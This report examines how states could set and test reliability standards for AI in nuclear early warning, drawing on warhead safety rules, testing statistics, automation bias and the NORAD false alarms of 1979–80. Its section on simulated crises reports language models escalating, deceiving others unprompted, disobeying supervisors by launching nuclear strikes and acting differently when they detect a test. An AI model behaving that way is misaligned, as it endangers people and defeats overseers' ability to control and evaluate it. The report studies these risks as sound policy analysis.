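Walske's criteria had most of what a checkable commitment needs. He gave each number a unit, treated normal and abnormal conditions separately, and tied both to a written description of what the weapon would encounter between the stockpile and its target. But the limits applied to new designs, and older weapons stayed in service for years without modern safety devices. A state adopting an AI standard would have to say whether it covers software already in use.

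Checking the second number directly would have meant crashing about a million warheads, so engineers relied on physics and design. They put "strong links" in the firing circuit, which block electrical energy unless they receive a distinctive signal. They also added "weak links", which fail in a fire before the strong links do and leave the weapon inoperable. If each of two barriers fails in one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million.

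This reasoning transfers poorly to learned software. Engineers know at what temperature a component melts, but they have no comparable law for when a neural network will misread an image. They can't multiply two models' error rates to estimate how often both will fail unless the models fail independently, and models trained on similar data often make the same mistake. Unlike a fire, an adversary may also search for the exact input that fools a classifier.

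The warhead standard also had an easier goal, because the safe result before arming is always no nuclear explosion. Warning software has no single safe output, since giving no warning is correct on nearly every day but disastrous during an attack. A state can still borrow the 1968 practice of writing down the limit, its unit and the abnormal conditions before design begins, but the figure of one in a billion is not necessarily right for software.

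### What existing standards could supply

Military AI policies supply an approval procedure. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and calls for realistic testing. It covers systems that select and attack targets, so it does not apply to warning software that only informs people. The directive may also change soon, so a rival would want to know which version a commitment relied on. When senators asked at a May 2026 hearing whether the department's rules were keeping pace, Under Secretary Emil Michael replied that the framework "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

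The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. An official could use it as a checklist of hazards and responsibilities. But NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and a reliability commitment needs that number.

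Functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must prevent accidents, does set numerical targets. The general international standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four levels. For equipment in continuous operation, the strictest level requires a dangerous failure rate below one in 100 million hours. These rates describe random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes careful development methods instead, because a design fault recurs whenever the same circumstances do. If a state cited the strictest level for a neural network, the reasoning behind the number would not apply. A more useful practice to adopt from this field is having a simple, well-understood component supervise a complicated one. In early warning, this could mean running the conventional detection software alongside the AI.

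Of existing guidance, aviation's addresses the closest problem. Conventional certification depends on tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for the numbers inside a trained model. In guidance issued in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and test how well the model handles data it has not seen. The guidance covers tools that assist or work with people, and assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. Drafters of a nuclear commitment could adopt much of this for the conditions of use and the rules on retraining. They would also have to account for a determined military opponent, and would lack the steady operating experience that aviation gets from routine flights.

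A state can organize this material as an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case might start with the claim that a warning tool will not increase the chance of a false alarm reaching national leaders, then divide that claim into smaller ones: the tool rarely mislabels a detection, crews notice when it does, and a separate sensor path remains unaffected. Each smaller claim needs evidence or an admission that evidence is missing. If engineers later add a data feed, they can use the case to see which claims depended on the old feeds.

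An assurance case can still be bad. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Requiring an assurance case ensures only that one is written, so someone must also be willing to reject a bad one.

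Participants in the 2026 roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which is a reason for caution about all these sources. The Federation of American Scientists therefore advises the US government not to assume that generic assurance frameworks will carry over to nuclear uses, and to build a testing regime specifically for them.

### What the United States has issued

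The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2025 that there was no government guidance for managing AI in nuclear command, and no known American metrics for assessing proposals to add it. However, this finding came from an unclassified workshop, and the United States certifies nuclear command systems under classified directives. The Biden administration had also repeated its "human in the loop" policy in a national security AI framework in October 2024. That policy restricts what AI may replace, but engineers can't use it to decide whether a warning tool is good enough.

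The federation has also proposed a way to fill the gap, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. Assessors would test AI in three areas:

- how often a model invents false content, using data like those it will meet in service;
- how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks.

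Five bodies would write the framework, including STRATCOM, DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses requirements and trade-offs for the US arsenal.

The proposal is strongest on evidence, especially because it requires testing exhausted people along with the software. But the hazards it covers come mostly from generative AI, while the simpler tools already used in early warning are more likely to mislabel things than to invent them. The proposal also sets no threshold and lists no changes that would void an approval. STRATCOM would help to write the test, administer it and use the product. In its current form, the proposal could inform a reliability commitment but could not serve as one.

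Congress has since acted on military AI in general. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that qualifier covers nuclear launches too, the rule is looser than Slotkin's. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

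The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Such reports could show when an approved tool has begun to fail. But a vote to open Senate debate had failed on 14 July, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with the committee's. No public American document appears to set a reliability threshold for AI in nuclear command.

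### Firebreaks

A commitment can include a firebreak, which doesn't need a performance threshold. A firebreak is a deliberate gap that stops a failure in one system from spreading to another. The Arms Control Association recommends that nuclear powers separate strategic early warning systems from those that authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and require a person to transfer the early warning output to the authorisation systems. Engineers could build the two networks with no cable, radio link or shared computer between them. An officer would read the warning on one screen and enter it by hand on another.

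A state could commit that "no warning algorithm has a connection to any system that can authorise or transmit a launch order". This is an architecture claim, and a single overlooked cable would make it false. It is therefore easier to state precisely than a performance claim, though inspecting a classified network has its own difficulties. It also stays true after the model is retrained, because retraining does not add a connection to the launch system.

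The gap stops software errors and intruders from crossing automatically. A person can still carry a mistake across it, and an officer who just copies the first screen adds almost no protection. Drafters can strengthen the rule by requiring the officer to consult the original sensor data and a second source before entering anything. This takes time, so the state should rehearse the procedure before promising it. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, is based on the view that the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but cannot prevent every kind of accident. The partners plan to test specific measures in tabletop exercises.

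"Firebreak" also has an administrative meaning, which drafters should keep separate from the physical one. The Federation of American Scientists uses "firebreaks" for administrative rules that prevent a support tool from being used for riskier work without new review, testing and authorisation. Suppose that analysts adopt a program to sort satellite pictures after the fact, and a warning centre later starts to watch its output live. The tool has a new function, even if no cable crosses the physical gap. A rule that voids the tool's approval when it gains a new user would prevent this, but a physical firebreak would not.

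### One pledge rewritten

Suppose a government has promised to "use only trustworthy AI to sort early-warning data." The tool ranks detections from infrared satellites and labels some of them "probable missile launch". The table expands this pledge into a full commitment. The numbers are illustrative, and a real state would have to justify its own.

| Part | Full commitment | What the state could publish |
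|---|---|---|
| Technology and function | One identified version of a trained classifier, which does not learn in service, ranks infrared detections for duty officers. It may not delete a detection. It has no connection to any system that can authorise or transmit a launch order. | All of it except the version and the maker |
| Conditions of use | Listed satellites, up to 1,000 detections a day, two trained officers on duty, and stated kinds of interference. Outside these limits the officers switch to the conventional software. | That limits exist and what happens outside them |
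| Threshold | No more than one false "probable missile launch" label in ten years of operation. No more missed launches than the conventional software on the same recordings. A separate limit for deliberate deception. | The false-alarm limit and the comparison, but not the miss rate or the deception limit |
| Evidence | An assurance case, tests on recordings that the developers have never seen, simulated attacks, trials with tired crews, and six months of operation with the output hidden from duty officers | The kinds of test and the length of the trial |
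| Who decides | A named safety authority outside both the programme that builds the tool and the command that uses it. Only the head of government may waive the standard, in writing. | The office, and the number of waivers each year |
| What voids approval | Retraining, a new data feed, a new connection, a new user or function, a breach of the threshold, or the passing of two years | The full list |

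The false-alarm limit is expressed in years of operation because a rival will find that easier to grasp than a rate per detection. At 1,000 detections a day, one false label in ten years is about one in 3.65 million detections. The cap on daily traffic matters because false labels would come twice as often if detections doubled and the software stayed equally accurate.

Publishing the miss rate would help an enemy more than reassure it, since the rate indicates how likely a launch is to go undetected. A rival mainly needs to know the false alarm rate, because a false alarm could lead the state to launch missiles at the rival's cities. The state's own overseers need both rates, because developers could otherwise meet the published limit on false alarms by making the tool so insensitive that it misses nearly every launch.

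A public version might read:

> Before we use any machine-learning tool to sort early-warning data, our nuclear safety authority will certify that it meets a standard fixed before testing. Within its certified limits, the tool will falsely report a missile launch no more than once in ten years of operation. It will never delete data or connect to a system that can authorise or transmit a launch order. If we retrain it, or give it a new data source, connection, user or function, the certificate lapses until the authority retests the tool. Each year we will publish the number of certificates granted, withdrawn and waived.

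A rival could now find the government in breach by learning, for example, that officers were using the tool before the authority had certified it, or that engineers had retrained it and kept the old certificate. Evidence about the error rate is less clear-cut. If the true rate were one false report in ten years, and the errors were independent, the chance of two or more in any given year would be about one in 200, so two known false reports in a year would be strong evidence against the claim but would not disprove it. The rival would then have good grounds to ask whether the tool had been working within its certified limits, and the government would need records to answer.

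## Testing an AI component against the standard

Once a state has set a standard, such as at most one false launch warning in ten years, its engineers have to find out whether the software meets it. They can run the software on many cases and count its mistakes, but this doesn't work for very strict standards. Nuclear warning software is especially hard to test because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, and because the officers who read the output also affect the result.

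### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. It gets through a single trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures then ask how large p could still be. By convention they take the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

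(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. For equipment that runs continuously, hours replace trials. Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours, and showing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years.

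A single failure during the test raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. If engineers then fix the fault, the testers strictly have to restart the count for the new version.

The 95 per cent figure means that a tool with a true failure rate above the limit would have a clean run at most 5 per cent of the time, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). It does not mean that the tool has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. A programme that tested twenty versions, all just bad enough to miss the standard, could expect one of them to pass, so the record should include the number of attempts.

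The rewritten pledge in the previous section limits the tool to one false launch label in 3.65 million detections. By this arithmetic, showing that the tool meets that limit takes nearly 11 million trials without a false label, which is 30 years' worth of detections. The six months of hidden operation in the same plan would, alone, rule out only a rate above about six false labels a year, so the rest of the evidence has to come from other sources.

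### The two papers of 1993

More than thirty years ago, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* against relying on tests for very strict standards. They considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years on a single machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines running in parallel.

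Butler and Finelli also examined whether debugging would reach the required reliability faster. Reliability growth models use the faults that engineers have already found and fixed to predict how often the repaired program will fail. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. They estimated that exposing the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

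*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by considering what an observer can infer from testing. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. The chance that it lasts another 10,000 is about one in eleven. Data from testing a command and control system also showed diminishing returns, because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures and the remaining ones take longer to appear. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times.

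Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Authorities could lower the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or stop claiming that experiments had established the number.

Butler and Finelli's paper contains an exception that matters for nuclear warning. Enough testing may be feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly in service but that testers can run quickly. If an input arrives once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to the one-in-a-billion standard takes about 16 months. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but a classifier that sees 10,000 events a year might. At a tenth of a second each, one computer could test it on 3 million events in three and a half days.

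A state has enough computing time to test for a failure rate of one in a million, but it lacks enough events, since 3 million of them would take 300 years to arrive. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers have moved the problem in the same way elsewhere. When simulated tests are quick to run, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides what the right answer was. They also complained that people cited them for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they had never claimed. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can collect.

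### Redundancy, prior evidence and proof

Engineers have three main ways to claim more than their tests show directly. The oldest is redundancy, but as with the barriers in a warhead, engineers can multiply the failure rates only if the failures are independent. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written software meets this condition, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies equally to trained models. Some inputs are hard for all versions, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

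A cleverer arrangement pairs a complicated channel with one so simple that it may have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the idea from the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up, and either can shut the reactor down. Suppose the complicated channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple channel contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. Assessors still have to justify both numbers, and a single mistaken belief could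 make them overconfident in both.

The argument is weaker for a warning system. Either channel may shut down a reactor because an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that such designs can cause more unwanted activations, which in early warning are false alarms. Designers could require both channels to agree before an alert goes out, but then an attack missed by either channel would trigger no alert. A processing stage shared by both channels can also undo the benefit of having two. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings. The flight controls used diverse software, but the filter had no diverse backup. An AI that merges the feeds of two warning sensors would be a shared stage of the same kind.

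Assessors can also take into account what they knew before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state a limited belief, such as "90 per cent confident that the design goal has been met", and then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers, assessors using the rule of three need 275 million miles without a fatality. Those who are already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers need only 69 million. Those with only 10 per cent confidence need 476 million, so this cautious method can also increase the amount of testing required.

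The same formula applied to a limit of one failure in a million gives about 750,000 clean trials for the confident assessor and 5.2 million for the doubtful one. The confident assessor needs fewer trials only because of the prior confidence of 90 per cent, and a rival would want to know where that figure came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer's track record is a weaker source. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no knowledge of a method and sees it succeed n times in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent therefore takes eight successes, and the estimate applies to a ninth tool only if it resembles the first eight.

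Engineers can also use formal proof. They write the required property in mathematical form and show that the software satisfies it for every input in a stated range, so the result does not depend on the number of trials. This works best on conventional code. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a proof that a system will produce a given output only if two modules agree, which closely resembles the American two-sensor rule for alerts.

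Engineers can also prove properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for a set of networks in a drone collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that within stated ranges a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had only 300 neurons, far fewer than large modern models have. A proof also requires a mathematical definition of the property, and nobody has one for "looks like a missile launch". For an image classifier, engineers can at most prove something narrower, such as that no change below a certain size will flip the label on a particular image.

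### Why almost every alarm is false

A tool can meet a demanding standard and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. The figures that follow are illustrative. A warning classifier sees 10,000 events a year and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000, so it produces about one false alarm a year. Real attacks come on average once a century, and the classifier detects 99 per cent of them. In a hundred years, leaders would get about 100 false alarms and one true one. The chance that any given alarm is real is

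0.99 / (0.99 + 100), or about 1 per cent.

This problem arises from the rarity of attacks, not from a flaw in the classifier. Harmless events outnumber attacks by a million to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If engineers cut that rate to one in 10 million, an alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 30 million trials on harmless events without a false alarm, equal to 3,000 years of ordinary events.

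The example also shows why a rival should distrust a claim of "99.99 per cent accuracy". This classifier is that accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would score even higher, because only about one event in a million is an attack. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a related problem with test records in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell whether all four were misses. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to treat such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

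Even with the same software, the chance that an alarm is real depends on the political situation. In a week of crisis when the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, the classifier would be expected to produce about 0.02 false alarms, so an alarm would have roughly a 34 per cent chance of being real. But crises also bring unusual activity in the air and on the ground. If that made false alarms ten times as frequent, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. To know which figure applied, a leader would need the tool's error rate in a crisis, which is the rate testers know least about.

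Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, reasoned along these lines on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missile launches. He judged the report false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

### Trials that resemble each other but not a war

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but in practice many are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how failures cluster. A system's inputs can drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. An unusual bank of cloud might give an infrared satellite several hundred similar detections in an afternoon. A classifier that gets the first one right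 will probably get them all right, so testers learn little more from the whole set than from a single trial.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence between trials can greatly affect the calculation. Salako and Zhao conclude that if assessors start with too little confidence in a system, testing it is futile until other evidence supports it. They found that a growing run of successes will eventually make such assessors less confident that the system is reliable enough, since strongly linked trials would also produce a long run of successes.

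Making tests representative is harder than making them independent. Warning agencies have some real recordings of missile tests, space launches and decades of harmless background, so testers can measure peacetime false alarms and check that the tool notices a single rocket. For a mass attack they have only simulations, which contain what their makers thought to put in. In October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack when its signal bounced off the rising moon. Its designers had not allowed for echoes from so far away, and a simulator built by the same people would probably have left them out too.

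Running more simulations does not make the simulator more accurate. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it gets a new missile's exhaust wrong in a way that matters, that chance is still 5 per cent after a billion simulated launches. Testing the tool on a second simulator from a different team helps somewhat, though both teams may rely on the same intelligence about the missile. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command and control in a real crisis, and he regards exercises and wargames as crucial but insufficient.

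Decision-support tools are even harder to score. Salako and Muhammad note that when a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which they can attempt for a few seconds of traffic. No one can do this credibly for advice to a president, because nobody observes how the rival would have reacted to the option not taken.

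All of these calculations also assume that inputs arrive by chance, but an adversary chooses them. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described a program they had trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. KataGo's record against normal opponents had not revealed this weakness. Likewise, a component's failure rate of one in a million on natural events does not predict how it will handle an event that an enemy has spent a year designing.

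### Testing the crew with the machine

A state may hope to claim credit for having a crew check the tool's warnings before issuing an alert. If the tool raises one false alarm a year and the crew catches nine out of ten, leaders will see an average of one every ten years. But experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that the crew would catch that many.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse than the others when it failed. They noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted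 it.

Results from students may not apply to missile-warning officers, and knowing more about AI might reduce automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of AI knowledge in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers. The experimenters varied how competent they said the adviser was.

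The relationship between knowledge of AI and trust in it was nonlinear. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described. This suggests that a short introductory course could make a state's crews more likely to over-rely on AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the overall pattern is a better guide to how crews would behave than the size of the differences.

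The remedy is to test the tool and the crew together by planting errors in the tool's output and counting how many the officers miss. The rule of three also applies to people. If a crew caught all of about 30 planted errors, the test would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, the crew would have to catch all of about 3,000.

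Planting that many errors would spoil the test, however, because a crew that sees errors every shift learns to look for them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Officers whose tool errs once a year would see errors far less often than that. A realistic trial would need long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, tired crews, and errors at moments they do not expect, and it would produce few data points per year. A state that reports a catch rate should therefore say how often it planted errors.

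### Language models in simulated crises

Language models raise a further worry because they can recommend actions as well as label data. Several groups have tested them by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two of these studies. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as national decision-makers, choosing among actions from trade agreements to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but in rare cases most of the models resorted to extreme violence or nuclear use.

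Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some deceived others without being told to, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Models with better reasoning were no safer. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale strategic attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give in.

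These results are evidence against assuming that a model that is cautious in ordinary use will also give cautious advice in a crisis. Average scores are also a poor guide, because the dangerous outputs in Rivera's study were outliers.

These experiments do not give a failure rate for any real system. The experimenters wrote the scenarios, chose the list of actions and gave the models an authority that no state is known to have given them. A game that offers a nuclear option and rewards winning may encourage people and models alike to use it. Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and ran language models through the same crisis. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. That sensitivity is a reason not to apply a percentage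 from one game to another.

The games also provide no evidence about a classifier that sorts infrared detections, because it has no strategy to pursue. They are most relevant to a state that wants a language model to draft options or predict a rival's moves. Such a state would have to run its own trials with the exact model, instructions and data it intended to use, and repeat them after every update. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes any result harder to interpret.

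### What each method can show

The two remaining methods look for specific weaknesses rather than measuring a rate. Interpretability research tries to determine what a model's internal numbers represent. It could reveal that a classifier had learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating launches with the time of day when most missile tests took place. Ordinary testing would miss this if the test recordings shared the pattern. But Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts generally would accept. For now, these methods are more useful for finding problems with a tool than for showing that it is fit to use.

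In red-teaming, specialists act as the adversary and try to make the system fail. One successful attack shows that the tested version does not meet the standard. A lack of successful attacks is harder to interpret, because it depends on the team's skill, time and access. A state that reports "no successful attacks" should also report whether the team could see the model's weights (its internal numbers), since a foreign intelligence service might have stolen them.

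| Method | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | "Fewer than one false alarm in a million events like these" | Events unlike the test set, including deliberate deception |
| Formal proof | "No alert can go out unless two sensor channels agree" | Whether the sensors are right and the written property was the one that mattered |
| Interpretability | "We found no sign that the model relies on the time of day" | How often the model fails, and what the method overlooked |
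| Red-teaming | "A team with full access failed to deceive it in three months" | Attacks that a better or luckier team would find |

Formal proof mostly supports claims about architecture. Claims about performance need statistical testing, and the other methods help to show how far the test results can be trusted outside the test set. An assurance case can combine evidence from all four methods, provided that strong evidence for one claim is not used to cover for weak evidence for another. For example, a proof that two channels must agree does not show that either channel can recognise a missile.

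Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that where the evidence falls short, authorities could set a less demanding requirement at the start of a system's life and openly defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. For a warning tool, that could mean extending the hidden trial. Three years without a false alarm would support a claim of fewer than one a year, provided that nobody retrained the model during that time.

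## Why a state's own assessment can be wrong, and how review can correct it

The people who run that hidden trial, read its records and decide whether the tool goes into service may all answer to the same government. Their decision is then a self-assessment, which can be wrong even if nobody lies. Two American failures with unusually full public records show how this happens. Neither system used machine learning, but in both cases officials had approved the software, and crews had to judge its output within minutes or less.

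### How honest officials approve a bad system

A company builds a warning tool for a procurement office, the office delivers it to a command, and a test unit judges whether it works. One budget pays for all of them. A tester who finds a fault delays colleagues and may make a superior miss a promised date. Even if nobody suppresses the finding, it can weaken each time someone summarizes it. "Fails in heavy cloud" in an engineer's notes can become "performs well in most conditions" in a briefing, and then "meets the requirement" in the summary that a minister reads.

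Secrecy excludes outsiders who might object to a state's assessment. At the 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable, participants said that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them. Developers, in turn, don't know enough about nuclear operations to foresee how their models would behave there. Few people have both kinds of knowledge and a security clearance, so those allowed to review a system can easily miss a fault.

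Deadlines also put pressure on officials to approve a system. A late programme has already spent its money, and the equipment it should replace is wearing out, so accepting the system now and repairing it later looks cheaper than another year of tests. Fear of a rival adds to the pressure. The federation notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats adoption as a race, and officials who think they are losing a race will see time spent on testing as dangerous in itself.

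Large systems often fail where their parts meet. Each contractor tests its own part against its own specification, and every part may pass even if nobody has tested what happens when one sends bad data to the next. Hays finds that too many responsibilities for American nuclear command remain divided among several organisations, even though the commander of STRATCOM formally leads the enterprise.

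### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, was testing new software on the computers that handled its live warnings. Its officials had seen the problem with this and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for "lack of funds", according to a briefing described in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

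In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that NORAD's computers lacked the capacity for the job and that NORAD had put off 49 warning requirements as a result. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds that eight contractors and four Air Force offices had shared the work on the system. An Air Force review group asked for a single contracting manager in 1977, but the division in charge refused. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) records that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979.

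Two months later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from waking the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him aboard.

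According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was running attack-simulation software to test the computers, and nobody could explain how the data reached the live displays. The Archive therefore calls the familiar story that someone loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. That story comes from Pentagon press briefings. On 4 December the United States nevertheless told the Soviet embassy that its forces were under "reliable control".

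The following March, NORAD's commander reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. Whatever the cause, Hartinger (1980) wrote, "stringent safeguards have been established to preclude a repetition". But the same letter listed a separate test facility among the major actions still to be taken, so he gave this assurance before the most obvious safeguard existed.

The next false warnings came from a part of the system that everyone had thought harmless. NORAD continuously tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. Early on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, saw 2 missiles on its screen and then 200, and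 its bomber crews started their engines.

NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, found that NORAD could not tell what it was transmitting. Officers at the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving different figures.

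The same component had already produced a six-second false display on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers added a program to catch the error. The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the program failed to stop it. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported this to Carter the next day in a memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), and said the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

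The sensors and the main computer had worked correctly. The message format turned a small electrical fault in the chip into a report of an attack, and no check compared the outgoing message with the data behind it. Hart and Goldwater also learned that NORAD had kept no records of false data produced by its own equipment. Its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year. In May 1980, no official could honestly have told another government the system's false-alarm rate.

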